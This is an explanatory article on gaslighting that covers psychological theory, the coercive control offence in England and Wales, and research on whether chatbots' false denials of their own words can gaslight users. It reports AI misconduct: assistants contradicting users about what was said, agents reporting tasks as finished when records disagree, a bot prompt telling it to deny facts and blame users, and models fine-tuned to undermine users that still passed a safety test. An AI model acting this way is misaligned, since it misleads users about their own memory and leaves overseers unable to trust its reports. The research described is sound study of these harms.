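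People also depend on those close to them to confirm their view of themselves and the world. According to a summary of the theory in *Workplace gaslighting* (2026), this dependence creates the trust that a gaslighter exploits. The gaslighter then creates a surprising situation and uses it to teach the victim to doubt their own mind, according to Discover Magazine's *Gaslighters Take Over the Learning Process, Making Their Targets Question Themselves*.

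Emily, for example, expects to find her keys where she left them, but they are gone. Her husband may have taken them, but that conflicts with what she expects of someone she trusts. He tells her she has lost them again. If she accepts this explanation, the missing keys no longer surprise her, but she now thinks of herself as forgetful. The next time something disappears, the same explanation will seem more likely. A friend who had seen the husband take the keys could interrupt this process, which may be one reason isolation and gaslighting so often occur together.

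The theory differs from Sweet's on who is vulnerable. Klein told McGill University that "it could happen to anyone, so long as they're trusting the wrong person". Sweet argues that gaslighting depends on inequality and that women usually lack the social power to gaslight men. There is evidence that men can be victims. Klein and colleagues' survey included 14 men, and Adair's review includes a study of older men by Bates and Carthy whose title begins "She convinced me I had Alzheimer's". Inequality could still affect how often gaslighting happens and how hard it is to escape, so the two theories are partly compatible.

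Neither theory has had a decisive test. Klein hopes future research will validate the parts of the learning model, and thinks it may find that some people are more susceptible, for instance because of past trauma. One useful test would follow couples over time to see whether people who trust their partners more are more likely to adopt a partner's false account of events.

### The offence in England and Wales

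Parliament made coercive control a crime in England and Wales through section 76 of the *Serious Crime Act 2015*. A person commits the offence if all of these conditions apply:

- They repeatedly or continuously behave towards another person in a controlling or coercive way.
- The two are "personally connected" at the time.
- The behaviour has a serious effect on the other person.
- The person responsible knows, or ought to know, that it will have a serious effect.

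An effect is serious if the victim fears on at least two occasions that the other person will use violence, or suffers alarm or distress that substantially disrupts their usual daily activities. Someone "ought to know" about the effect if a reasonable person with the same information would know about it.

The law now covers current and former spouses and partners, relatives, and people who are or have been parents of the same child. The *Serious Crime Act 2015* originally covered people outside a current intimate relationship only if they lived with the victim. Odysseos (2023), in *Controlling and Coercive Behaviour in an Intimate or Family Relationship*, dates the change to 5 April 2023. The offence doesn't apply to a person's treatment of a child under 16 for whom they are responsible.

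An accused person has a defence if they believed they were acting in the other person's best interests and their behaviour was reasonable. This might protect someone who takes over the finances of a partner with dementia. The defence isn't available if the behaviour made the victim fear violence. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

Sweet writes that gaslighting became an official part of UK criminal law in 2015 and that prosecutors had since charged more than 300 people with it. This is misleading, because section 76 of the Serious Crime Act 2015 doesn't mention gaslighting and covers controlling behaviour of any kind. Stark and Hester report 3,937 arrests between January 2016 and June 2017, of which 666, or about 17%, led to charges. Those figures don't measure how many cases involved a partner distorting what had happened.

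Like Adair's definition, section 76 requires both behaviour and an effect, but the effect is different. If a husband repeatedly hides his wife's keys and she becomes too distressed to go to work, his behaviour could meet the test. If she calmly concludes that she is forgetful and lets him manage her life, he may have distorted her sense of reality more successfully, but prosecutors may find it harder to show fear or distress.

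A victim of coercive control might be a hesitant witness, because her partner has taught her to doubt her own memory. Stark and Hester discuss critics who warned that the less tangible parts of coercive control would make prosecutors depend more on victims' testimony. Scotland's Domestic Abuse Act of 2018 reduces this problem. Its test is whether a reasonable person would expect the behaviour to frighten or harm the partner, so the victim doesn't have to prove that it did.

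### What questionnaires measure

Researchers have developed several questionnaires on coercive control, but some barely cover gaslighting. In *Psychometric Properties of the Coercion in Intimate Partner Relationships Scale*, Wilson and Timmons Fritz (2021) tested one that treats coercion as a demand, a threat if the victim disobeys, and surveillance to check whether the victim complies. The questionnaire has 48 questions about demands, 31 about threats, 13 about surveillance and 16 about how the victim responds to demands. Respondents say how often each thing has happened in the past three months.

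This structure captures much of what Adriana's boyfriend did. But someone whose partner made no demands or threats and never checked up on them, yet insisted every day that conversations had gone differently, could get the scale's lowest possible score. Wilson and Timmons Fritz compared the scale with an older checklist, which includes the item "told me I was crazy" and has sections on blaming and on minimising abuse. However, being called crazy is different from having one's memory disputed, and the checklist's score is a single total of all the answers.

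A newer scale measures psychologically abusive behaviour and its effects separately. In *Development and Validation of the Psychological Abuse in Relationships Scale*, McLindon, Brown and colleagues (2025) surveyed 765 women in Australia about their experience of 31 such behaviours and the impact. This fits the argument that gaslighting requires both a tactic and an effect, although the scale covers psychological abuse as a whole.

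The Gaslighting Questionnaire, which *Why are we willing to tolerate manipulation?* describes, has ten questions about how acceptable people find various gaslighting tactics. It measures tolerance of the tactics, so a high score doesn't show whether a partner has used them. An earlier paper also called *Workplace gaslighting* (2023) developed a scale for gaslighting at work and had eleven experts review the questions. Its results may not apply to couples, because an employee can usually go home to people who aren't involved.

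Of the 63 studies in Adair's review that collected data, 47 were purely qualitative and only six purely quantitative. The review covered only work available in English, and 82 of its 97 records came from the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia or Canada. Their findings about gaslighting may not hold in countries where families, police and courts work differently.

Most of the studies also depend on what survivors remember, sometimes years later. Their accounts are good evidence of how the abuse felt and how it affected their lives, but weaker evidence of exactly what each partner said, because researchers usually hear only one side and have no record of the conversation. Survivors' own recordings could help establish what was said, though listening to them might be painful and a partner who discovered them could become dangerous.

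## Can an assistant gaslight someone without meaning to?

A partner who lies about yesterday's argument usually has some reason to. A model that generates "I never gave you that date" has, as far as anyone knows, no wish to make the user doubt themselves. People who call such replies gaslighting are therefore relying on an argument like this one, usually without spelling it out:

1. Gaslighting is a matter of what someone does and how it affects another person, whatever the motive.
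2. Assistants do what gaslighters do.
3. Some users come to trust their own memory or judgement less as a result.
4. So assistants can gaslight people without meaning to.

The conclusion follows only if "gaslighting" means the same thing throughout. Each premise is true in some sense, but definitions that don't require a motive tend to add other conditions, which many of an assistant's false denials don't meet.

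### Whether gaslighting needs a motive

Much of the philosophical debate starts from a 2014 article by Kate Abramson, who defines gaslighting as emotional manipulation in which the gaslighter tries to make someone feel that their reactions, perceptions, memories or beliefs have no basis. McDonald (2024), in *Communicative Gaslighting*, quotes Abramson's view that a "destructive impulse" separates this from mere denial, because the gaslighter wants to leave the other person with no standpoint from which to disagree. Abramson says in Michigan Public's *Are you sure you know what 'gaslighting' is?* (2026) that ordinary liars are "just trying to get you to believe something".

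Abramson allows that gaslighters may not be conscious of what they are trying to do, but the account still requires intent, because an unconscious desire is still a desire. To count as a gaslighter on this account, a model would need some counterpart to that desire. The likely causes of false denials (missing text, confusion about who is speaking, training on ratings) could all operate without one.

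McDonald objects that underlying desires are hard for anyone to observe, and proposes asking how the behaviour typically functions instead. Gaslighting functions to undermine the target's trust in their own faculties, whether or not the gaslighter wants that. An assistant seems able to meet this definition, but McDonald limits the standard form of gaslighting to intentional misrepresentation. The closest evidence of intentional misrepresentation in a model is the finding that small models often failed to retract answers they could identify as wrong when asked separately. But being able to identify an error isn't the same as intending to hide it, and those errors were about the world rather than the conversation.

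Podosky, another philosopher whose work McDonald discusses, drops even this condition. In Podosky's example, a woman reports that a man brushed against her bottom, and a colleague answers in good faith, "I'm sure it was innocent." Podosky counts this as gaslighting because repeated replies of this kind are likely to make her doubt her ability to interpret what happens to her. But Podosky counts good-faith remarks only if the listener belongs to a marginalised group and is already prone to self-doubt for that reason. An assistant could then gaslight one user and not another with the same sentence.

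The account that suits assistants best is probably the one in Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *Gaslighting and Epistemic Competence*. It treats gaslighting as a dilemma for the victim, who must either trust the speaker and doubt their own competence, or reject the claim and face the consequences of deciding that the speaker is unreliable or malicious. Roughly, speaker A gaslights listener B by making a claim if:

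- A communicates the claim intentionally.
- B knows, and A is in a position to know, that the claim would give B good reason to doubt their own competence in some area if it were true.
- A doesn't know that the claim is true, or that B lacks this competence.
- B gives significant weight to what A says.

Suppose a model can communicate something intentionally. "I didn't give you 31 March" is false, so the assistant can't know it to be true, and many users give weight to what an assistant tells them. It is less clear that the claim reflects badly enough on the user. Kirk-Giannini points out that one slip in a hard calculation is poor evidence that someone can't do arithmetic, whereas mistaking a yellow vase for a blue one in ideal conditions suggests that something is wrong with their perception. Misremembering a date from several messages ago is more like the arithmetic slip, but misreading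 a date while looking at the message, as the user must be doing if the assistant is right that it says 14 March, is more like mistaking the vase's colour.

Bing's claim that the year was 2022 and ChatGPT's claim that "seventeen" has three e's challenged abilities that rarely fail, but neither user seems to have given the claim much weight. A more believable denial tends to give the user less reason to doubt their competence. Repetition could change that, because someone who accepts ten corrections about what they read or wrote has far more reason to worry about their memory than someone who accepts one.

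Kirk-Giannini calls weaker cases "bullshitting" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, which means speaking without regard for the truth. An example is colleagues who tell someone that her reasoning must have gone wrong somewhere, without explaining how. "Bullshitting" may describe many of an assistant's denials better than "gaslighting" does.

Having evidence for a false claim can also excuse it. In *Gaslighting, Misogyny, and Psychological Oppression* (2019), the philosopher Cynthia Stark imagines that Norm keeps arriving late to meet Robin because his faulty calendar app records the wrong times. When Robin complains, Norm says he was on time. Stark concludes that he isn't gaslighting Robin, because he has evidence for what he says. An assistant is in Norm's position if its context contains only a summary mentioning 14 March, but not if it still has the original message.

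*Defining Gaslighting in Intimate Partner Violence*, a survey of victim-survivors and support workers, identifies intention, repetition and imbalances of power as controversial parts of the definition. According to Simply Psychology's *Most Young Adults Recognize Gaslighting But Definitions Still Vary*, university students could generally recognise gaslighting in described scenarios but disagreed about whether it requires intent. Adair reasonably leaves open whether gaslighting requires intent, but people who reject that position haven't misunderstood the word.

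### An assistant and a controlling partner

An assistant's replies can read much like a gaslighter's. Cynthia Stark describes two tactics, "sidestepping" the evidence and "displacing", which means blaming the other person's judgement on some defect in them. In one example, Robin complains about lateness, and Norm quickly defends himself and says that Robin is "too sensitive". Bing did much the same in the argument about the year, when it blamed the user's phone and conduct. The resemblance weakens when the comparison includes the rest of the relationship.

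In Sweet's Scientific American article, a woman called Chandra describes a 12-year marriage in which her husband routinely cheated on her, then called her "crazy", "jealous" and "paranoid" when she produced evidence. An assistant may give false denials to thousands of people, but the repetition that matters for each of them is how often it happens to that person, and there are no good figures on this. *Can AI Gaslight You?* (Stern, 2023) considers a two-hour chat in which Bing's assistant told the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose that he wasn't happily married. Stern, the psychoanalyst who wrote *The Gaslight Effect*, sees gaslighting behaviour in it, but not an abusive gaslighting relationship, because the conversation had a definite start and finish. A longer pattern is easier to imagine with assistants that remember earlier chats.

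Chandra's husband had a stake in what she believed, because he had affairs to hide. An assistant gains nothing if a user accepts that the date was always 14 March, and it's hard to see what its developer gains either. Developers do benefit from keeping people talking, though. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) links chatbots' agreeableness partly to training that favours replies which keep users engaged. *Exploring the "Banality" of Deception in Generative AI* (2026) argues that an agreeable, supportive style can do cumulative harm although nobody designed it to be "evil". Both papers help to show that harm doesn't require malice, but the harm they describe comes from too much agreement, whereas an assistant that denies its own words is contradicting the user.

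The comparison is stronger for authority. A partner has authority because the victim loves and trusts them, and an assistant can have it because it seems knowledgeable and impartial. The European Union's AI Act requires providers to tell people when they are dealing with AI, but *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) argues that this disclosure may deepen users' trust instead of making them more careful. Cynthia Stark argues that a manipulator has leverage only over someone who cares what the manipulator believes. Users may care about an assistant's answer on a benefits deadline but not about its assessment of their memory.

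Adriana's boyfriend isolated her by having friends watch her at school, and Delma's husband isolated her by frightening her into staying indoors. An assistant can't stop a user from showing the chat to someone else, but a user who is already isolated may have nobody to show it to. That makes a false denial more dangerous, even though the assistant didn't cause the isolation.

Victims of coercive control learn that they will be punished for disagreeing. A gaslighter can also threaten the victim directly, as when Humbert Humbert, the narrator of Nabokov's *Lolita*, warns his wife that her accusations will ruin her life. The user of a chat assistant risks little more than a scolding and can end the conversation.

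Chandra's husband delayed paying bills on purpose, then blamed her when the electricity went off, which helped convince her that she depended on him. Most people can stop using an assistant more easily than they can leave a marriage, but some become attached. *Manipulation and the AI Act* describes research on Replika, a chatbot marketed as an "AI friend", which found that users could become attached to it if they felt it gave them emotional support and security. Some considered it a friend while knowing it wasn't human.

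An assistant comes closest to having a partner's power over someone when an institution gives it authority. *A LINDDUN-based Privacy Threat Modeling Framework for GenAI* (2026), a paper on anticipating privacy risks, describes a hypothetical personnel department's chatbot that tells an employee their holiday is approved and later denies having said so. The employee can't choose a different personnel department, may lose money on a booked trip, and could face discipline for being absent. Unlike an ordinary chat about a form, this case combines authority, dependence and possible punishment.

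Assistants therefore do what gaslighters do in individual replies, but mostly not in the wider pattern of their behavior. That pattern matters even on accounts of gaslighting that don't require a motive. McDonald writes that gaslighting often consists of many incidents, and that the pattern is the best guide to how wrong any one of them is.

### Annoyance and lost self-trust

Many people who complain of gaslighting by an assistant are sure that they are right. Husk, for example, could count the e's in "seventeen" and kept arguing. Such users trust the assistant less, and may be angry, waste an hour or give up on the product. Users who had lost trust in themselves might instead stop objecting to mistakes they notice, or begin asking the assistant to settle what they themselves said.

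Distress doesn't show which of these has happened. Roose had trouble sleeping after the conversation with Bing, and Stern asks readers how many effects of gaslighting, including second-guessing themselves and feeling confused, they would recognise in Roose's place. But a conversation can be disturbing without making anyone doubt their memory. Stern also warns that anxiety, depression or low self-esteem can cause the same symptoms.

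Self-doubt can also be reasonable. Spear (2020), in *Epistemic dimensions of gaslighting*, describes a victim who trusts both herself and the gaslighter when the two disagree about whether she is reliable. Spear asks when it would be reasonable for her to give way, because people do sometimes learn from others that their memory has failed. If the benefits office had set the date of 31 March and the user wrongly remembered hearing it from the assistant, the assistant would be right to say so, and the user would be right to believe it.

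A user who has seen an assistant do well at finding deadlines and explaining forms may reasonably trust it on such matters. But that record is weak evidence that the assistant is right about who said what earlier in the conversation.

A moment's doubt is also very different from lasting harm. Liu and his wife began to doubt their memory of a meeting after ChatGPT rewrote an email about it, but they evidently recovered their confidence, since Liu went on to write about the mistake. Even briefly losing confidence in one memory could matter if the user acts on it. But Michigan Public's interviewees describe much more serious effects in victims of abuse, who no longer know what or whom to trust and have to rebuild that ability gradually.

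### Whether scrolling up is enough

The transcript is the best reason to doubt that an assistant can gaslight anyone for long. A user who is told "I didn't give you 31 March" needs only seconds to find the message with that date, and the assistant normally can't change it. Emily had no recording of where she had left her keys, and in the 1944 film, Paula needs a police inspector to confirm that she isn't imagining the gaslights dimming.

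McDonald's example from George Orwell's *Animal Farm* shows how much this protection matters. One of the farm's first rules forbids animals to use beds. The pigs move into the farmhouse beds, secretly add "with sheets" to the rule painted on the barn, and insist that it always read that way. The other animals doubt their memory because the record they would have relied on now matches the pigs' claim.

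In the same scene, Squealer, the pigs' spokesman, also tells the animals that a bed is only a place to sleep, so a pile of straw is a bed too. McDonald calls this "locutionary" gaslighting, in which the speaker knowingly misrepresents what words meant so that listeners doubt their grasp of language. An assistant that says it "was referring to the end of the month in which forms are due" does something similar, though perhaps not knowingly. The user can confirm the words in a transcript and still wonder whether they misunderstood them.

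Checking is also harder in some settings. In a spoken conversation there may be nothing on screen, so the user has to find a written version, if the product keeps one. After a long chat, some users will ask the assistant to look back for them. If the software has replaced the early messages with a summary, the assistant may search the summary instead of the original messages and repeat the denial with apparent evidence. Other users may never look, because they assume that a computer remembers a conversation better than they do. This is the most serious problem for the argument from transcripts, since people who have begun to doubt themselves may not think it worth checking.

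A transcript therefore protects people who consult it and believe what they read. It makes lasting self-doubt much less likely than in an abusive relationship, where the victim often has only their memory. An assistant would most plausibly gaslight someone who relies on it heavily, mostly by voice or in very long chats, and who doesn't check its many false accounts of what they said. That person could lose trust in themselves without anyone intending it, and the definitions that don't specify a motive would give good grounds for calling this gaslighting.

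### Who would be responsible

People can't sensibly blame a model the way they blame an abusive husband. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, had twenty researchers probe AI agents for two weeks and found several cases in which an agent reported finishing a task but the computer's records contradicted the report. The paper uses "responsibility" only for the accountability of people and institutions. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* considers whether there are cases in which nobody can rightly answer for what a chatbot has said, and argues that the case for such gaps is stronger for chatbots than for other technologies.

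A developer can be at fault without wanting users to doubt themselves. McDonald suggests that a person who undermines someone in good faith may not deserve blame, provided they haven't been negligent or reckless about the effect of their words. The same standard can apply to a company. A developer has some excuse if it couldn't have foreseen that shortening the context would produce false denials. That excuse weakens if users keep reporting them and the company neither fixes the problem nor warns anyone. The offence in section 76 shows that the law can combine harm with carelessness about harm, because it tests what a person "ought to know", but it covers only people with a close personal connection.

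Whether the company can be called a gaslighter is a separate question. Abramson sees gaslighting as a form of interaction between people, according to Indiana University's *On Gaslighting*, a page about Abramson's book of that name. Publishers Weekly's *On Gaslighting* reports that Abramson also rejects the idea that social structures can gaslight. "Negligence" already describes a company that ignores a known fault, and using that word avoids arguing over whether a company can have a destructive impulse.

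Sometimes, however, a person does intend it. *Botender* (2025), a paper on software that lets online communities design bots together, includes a bot task named "gaslight". Its instructions tell the bot to deny clear facts, contradict its earlier answers, call upset users irrational and blame them for any misunderstanding. The person who wrote them may have been joking, but still intended the bot to confuse people. Under Abramson's account, this is gaslighting if the writer really meant to undermine someone, because the bot is then only the means, like the gaslights in the film.

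### What machine-learning papers mean by "gaslighting"

Li, Zhu and colleagues set out to produce such behaviour in *Can a Large Language Model Be a Gaslighter?* (2024), which they presented in 2025 at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. They had ChatGPT write 2,000 conversations in which an assistant gradually leads a fictional user to think badly of themselves, along with matching conversations in which the assistant is supportive. They then trained three open-weight models on this material.

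Training on the harmful conversations lowered the models' resistance to gaslighting prompts by an average of 29%, as scored by the researchers themselves. Training that paired harmful conversation histories with supportive replies raised resistance by about 12% but lowered general helpfulness by around 2%. The models trained to gaslight did about as well as the originals on a standard test of dangerous questions, so a developer who relied on that test would have missed the change.

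The paper shows that someone can deliberately make a model undermine people, at least with the older models tested, but it doesn't show that assistants do this unprompted. Its idea of gaslighting is also broad. In one example, a user who likes travelling says they failed a maths test, and the model suggests that their passion for travel may have distracted them. This could hurt someone's confidence, but it doesn't misreport anything either side said, and many people would call it an unhelpful guess.

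In other machine-learning papers, the user is the gaslighter. For *Reasoning Models Are More Easily Gaslighted Than You Think*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave three models questions about pictures, diagrams and charts. They challenged only the correct answers, with replies like "No, that's incorrect. Please verify your answer." Average accuracy fell from 73% to 48% for OpenAI's o4-mini, from 68% to 41% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and from 69% to 41% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the models gave up between 35% and 42% of their correct answers. In one example, a model correctly counted four people wearing hats, then changed its answer to five and made up a reason.

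Zhu and colleagues also built a harder test of 1,025 questions, on which accuracy fell by more than 53 percentage points. They scored each candidate question by how many fewer models answered it correctly after the challenge than before, and gave priority to those with high scores. They then tested the same three models on the chosen questions, so a large fall was almost guaranteed. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how often models give way on ordinary questions.

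These results measure how readily a model gives in to a user, who may be wholly sincere. A headline claim that AI is "easily gaslighted" therefore describes nearly the opposite of what users mean when they complain that an assistant gaslights them. The two faults also need opposite fixes, since a model that gives in too easily should hold its position more often and one that denies its own mistakes should hold it less often.

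### Whether the word trivialises abuse

Abramson thinks people apply "gaslighting" too widely. "If everything gets called gaslighting, nobody takes it seriously anymore," Abramson told Michigan Public, whose article opens with a television host using the word about fuel prices. In the same article, Stern says that a disagreement isn't gaslighting and that minimising the abuse doesn't help the people who suffer it. Writing about chatbots stretches the word further. Tom's Guide's *AI isn’t gaining consciousness — it’s just gaslighting you* applies it to assistants that reinforce a user's unusual ideas, but an assistant that agrees with everything a user believes gives them no immediate reason to doubt their own mind.

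Sweet says that many of the women interviewed for her research described learning the word "gaslighting" as a "light bulb moment" because it named something they had found confusing. The word may become less helpful in this way if people come to associate it with chatbot errors such as miscounting letters. This is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested whether talk of AI gaslighting changes how people respond to victims of abuse.

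Users who say an assistant gaslighted them are often trying to describe something specific. Sweet compares gaslighting to "watching something happen and then being told that's not what's happening", and a false denial fits that description. Taking the complaint seriously doesn't require agreeing that the assistant is an abuser. A developer or support worker who hears "it gaslighted me" can ask what the assistant said, how often it happened and whether the person now trusts their own memory less. "Denial" is the more accurate word if the person only wants the right date and an admission of the mistake, but the harm deserves attention under any name if they have stopped trusting what they remember.

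## What happens to people's memory and confidence when a machine contradicts them?

No published experiment appears to have tested whether an assistant's false denials make users trust their own memory less. The closest evidence comes from two kinds of study. In the first, a chatbot or computer gives people false information about a video, an article or some pictures, and researchers measure the effect on their memory. In the second, a robot makes a mistake and then denies it or apologises, and researchers measure how much people still trust it.

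### False memories after talking to a chatbot

For *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024), Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues showed 200 people a silent security video of an armed robbery. Three of the four groups then answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which contained a false detail. One of these five was about a security camera where the robbers "dropped off the car", although they had arrived on foot.

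The first group answered on an online form. The second answered a "police chatbot" that followed a fixed script. The third answered a chatbot that ran on a language model, which told people that their answers were correct and elaborated on the false details they had accepted. A control group skipped the questions. Everyone then took a memory test and repeated it a week later:

| Group | False memories straight away (of 5) | After a week |
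|---|---|---|
| No questions | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| Online form | 1.08 | 1.46 |
| Scripted chatbot | 1.34 | 1.42 |
| Language-model chatbot | 1.82 | 1.84 |

Immediately after the questions, the language-model group had more false memories than the control group by about 1.2 standard deviations, a large effect, and more than the online-form group by about 0.7, a fairly large one. Chatbot users accepted an average of 1.82 of the five false details, or 36.4%, which the paper at one point wrongly describes as the share of users who were misled. The language-model group had 3.4 times as many false memories as the control group at first and 1.8 times as many a week later, because the control group made more mistakes by then.

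The two chatbots asked the same questions, so the difference between them came from the language model's feedback, which always agreed with the user. The language model never told anyone that their memory was wrong, so the study is better evidence about sycophancy than about denial. It also did not make people less sure of what they remembered correctly, since confidence in true memories was almost the same in all four groups.

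Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025), in *Slip Through the Chat*, came closer to finding self-doubt. They had 180 people read an article and assigned them to five groups. One group did nothing further, two read either an honest or a misleading summary, and two discussed the article with either an honest or a misleading chatbot. Hedrih (2026), in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*, reports that each group had 36 people, who then said whether each of 15 points, five of them false, had appeared in the article.

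The people who talked to the misleading chatbot had the most false memories and the fewest correct ones. They were also less confident in their correct memories than people in the honest groups. The published abstract says the misleading summary increased false memories too, but Hedrih reports that this smaller rise could have been due to chance. An unsigned blog post, *Still Using Gemini to Read Papers?*, says the misleading chatbot made false memories 2.92 times as likely as reading the article alone. That is close to the ratio in the robbery study, though it's unclear whether the post compares rates or odds.

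It is unclear why confidence in true memories fell in one study and not in the other, though the police chatbot's praise may have prevented a drop. The misleading chatbot added details to a discussion and didn't dispute what people said they had read.

Zhou, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Tell Me What I Missed*, had 28 people watch a 36-second robbery video and write a witness statement with help from GPT. Some used unmodified GPT, and others used a version that followed a standard protocol for interviewing eyewitnesses. In the second group, people's sense of how clearly they remembered the event matched their actual recall better. Every participant used GPT, so the study can't show whether they would have remembered more without it.

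### Adopting someone else's account

In psychology, "memory conformity" is the tendency to adopt another person's account of an event both people witnessed. It can happen when source monitoring fails. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) describes this failure as confusing what one was told with what one observed.

*The misinformation effect* (Wiechert, Verschueren and colleagues, 2026) repeated a classic experiment that Elizabeth Loftus and colleagues published in 1978. Participants watched a car accident staged in the video game *Grand Theft Auto*. In a second session they read statements, supposedly by other witnesses, that gave correct, false or no information about a traffic sign. People who had read the false statements picked the correct sign less often than the controls.

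Some of those people may have remembered the right sign but gone along with the other witnesses. To check, the researchers repeated the experiment with four possible answers and let participants bet points on their confidence. The effect shrank but did not disappear, so politeness or a wish to please the experimenters explains only part of it. Similarly, a chat user who replies "OK, my mistake" may believe it, or may just want to get on with the form.

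In a third version, the false information came before the accident, and a two-option test found no effect. Wiechert and colleagues warn that the reversed order may explain this. A false denial comes after the statement it denies, which is the order in which misinformation had an effect.

A machine can distort people's memories, as another witness can. Chan and colleagues describe an earlier study in which a social robot gave people wrong information before a memory test. The robot influenced them about as much as a human did, and 77% of the false words appeared in their memories. The words were emotionally neutral, and people probably cared little whether they remembered them correctly.

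### Losing faith in one's own memory

People can adopt a false detail, such as one about the robbers' car, and still think their memory is excellent. "Memory distrust" is a person's scepticism about how well their own memory works. Gudjonsson and MacKeith coined the term for people who came to doubt their memories profoundly because of improper police questioning.

Researchers can try to produce memory distrust by giving people false feedback. *Memory distrust and imagination inflation* describes an experiment by Van Bergen and Jelicic in which first-year university students recalled eight events from their childhoods. The experimenters praised some students' performance and criticised others', regardless of how well they had done, and gave a third group no feedback.

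In *The effects of false feedback on state memory distrust*, Zhang, Otgaar and colleagues (2025) ran a larger experiment in which a computer contradicted correct memories. Their 622 participants looked at 40 pictures and returned the next day for a test that mixed old pictures with new ones. In one group, each time someone correctly recognised an old picture, there was a 20% chance that the program told them it was new. It then told everyone in that group that they had wrongly "recognised" more pictures than average. A second group was told that they had forgotten more pictures than average, and a control group received no feedback. Everyone then took another test with different pictures.

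The researchers measured how willing people were to say that they had seen a picture before. Their measure, the response criterion, is

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where H is the share of old pictures a person recognises and F is the share of new pictures they wrongly call old. The function z converts each share into standard deviations on a bell curve. A score of zero means the person doesn't lean either way, and a higher score means they need stronger evidence before saying "I saw that".

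The control group's criterion averaged 0.16. People told that they remembered things that hadn't happened averaged 0.40, and people told that they forgot things averaged −0.15. The two groups shifted by roughly half a standard deviation in opposite directions. For example, if someone who recognises 80% of old pictures and wrongly accepts 20% of new ones had their criterion rise by 0.24 while their memory stayed equally good, they would recognise about 73% of the old pictures and accept 14% of the new ones. They would make fewer false claims but also reject some accurate memories.

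People's ratings of their own memory changed much less. Asked to rate from 1 to 10 whether they would probably remember things that had not happened, people who had received that feedback averaged 4.49, against 3.96 in the control group. The difference, 0.23 standard deviations, could be chance. An earlier experiment by Dudek and Polczyk produced a difference of about one standard deviation. Participants in the newer study could also win a bonus for accuracy, so they may have become more cautious as a strategy without losing faith in their memory.

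On eight-point scales, the false feedback also lowered people's belief that they had seen the pictures by 0.46 points and their feeling of remembering them by 0.28 points. Other research also finds that contradiction changes belief more easily than recollection. Contradiction can leave someone with a "non-believed memory", a vivid recollection of something they no longer think happened. A user would have one if they could still picture "31 March" on the screen but accepted the assistant's word that it was never there.

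### Giving way to a chatbot's arguments

The program in the picture study only said that an answer was wrong, but an assistant can also argue, as GPT-4 did with the consultants who questioned it. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested how often people give in during such conversations. In the first of four experiments, 123 students answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. They then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, which had instructions to argue for a particular answer whether or not it was true.

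The first four conversations were about answers the students had been very sure of, with an average confidence of 91%. Even so, when the chatbot argued for a wrong answer in the first conversation, 61% of students switched to it. Seeing the correct answer after each conversation helped students resist wrong arguments. A chatbot that was always wrong persuaded 56% of the students who disagreed with it in the first conversation and 35% in the fourth. Without this feedback, people in the later experiments didn't learn to trust a reliable chatbot more than an unreliable one. They accepted the always-wrong chatbot's position 48% of the time and the always-right chatbot's position 38% of the time.

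The students could tell that the always-wrong chatbot was unreliable, but not why. They rated honest error and deliberate deception as almost equally likely explanations.

These results show how readily people abandon their own reasoning, but may not apply to memory. The researchers chose questions that people often get wrong, and users can reasonably suspect that a chatbot knows more physics than they do. The chatbot has no such advantage about what it wrote five messages ago, because the user read it too.

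### What denial does to trust in the machine

*Robots who goof*, from the University of Michigan School of Information, describes an experiment by Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert on what people think of a robot that won't admit a mistake. In a virtual warehouse, 164 people checked boxes that a robot picked by serial number. When the robot picked a wrong box, it apologised, explained the error, promised to do better or denied the mistake. Its denial, "I picked the correct box so something else must have gone wrong", is much like an assistant insisting that a demonstrated error was not an error.

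A later experiment with 240 people tested the same four responses over repeated mistakes, and none had fully restored the robot's trustworthiness after the third mistake (University of Michigan School of Information, *Robot*, 2023). Esterwood and Robert analyzed 22 such studies with a total of 3,763 participants (Hindi, *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust*, 2025). The robots' responses had a small overall effect on trust compared with saying nothing, which Esterwood called "not practically meaningful". Apologies and explanations worked best. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) lists combining the two among the most effective strategies.

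Denial can do more damage than no response in some conditions, according to a summary of earlier experiments in *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026). In *I Don't Believe You* (Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati, 2019), 82 people played a competitive game with a robot that broke a promise. Players were more likely to retaliate when the robot denied a breach that looked like a failure of integrity rather than competence.

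Research on chatbots has concentrated on what happens when they admit errors. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, Sen and Lee (2026) had 120 people chat with a friendly bot called Drew, which told them something false about health, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Later, either Drew itself, an expert chatbot or a web page corrected the claim. All three corrections changed people's beliefs about equally well. On a seven-point scale, people rated Drew's trustworthiness at 5.59 when it corrected itself, 4.79 when the expert chatbot did and 4.76 when the web page did. Drew's advantage from correcting itself was about 0.6 standard deviations in both comparisons.

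Sen and Lee conclude that self-correction avoided any damage to Drew's credibility, but they can't establish this because they had no group in which Drew made no error and measured trust only at the end. The results do show that it is better for a chatbot to correct itself than to leave the correction to someone else. Drew never denied its mistake, so the study can't show how a denial would have affected trust. *Who's Sorry Now* (Ashktorab, 2025) tested three kinds of chatbot apology on 162 people but didn't test denial either.

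The robot experiments measured people's trust in the robot, not in themselves. Participants assigned to check the boxes had good reason to trust what they saw, but those in the memory experiments could not go back to the video or pictures. Whether people blame the machine or themselves may therefore depend on what they can check.

### From the laboratory to a chat

A chat usually keeps a record of what was said, so the false-memory rates above probably overstate how much a false denial would affect a user who scrolls up. The disputed message is also often only minutes old, whereas Zhang and colleagues tested people's memory of the pictures a day later. A fresher memory should be harder to change.

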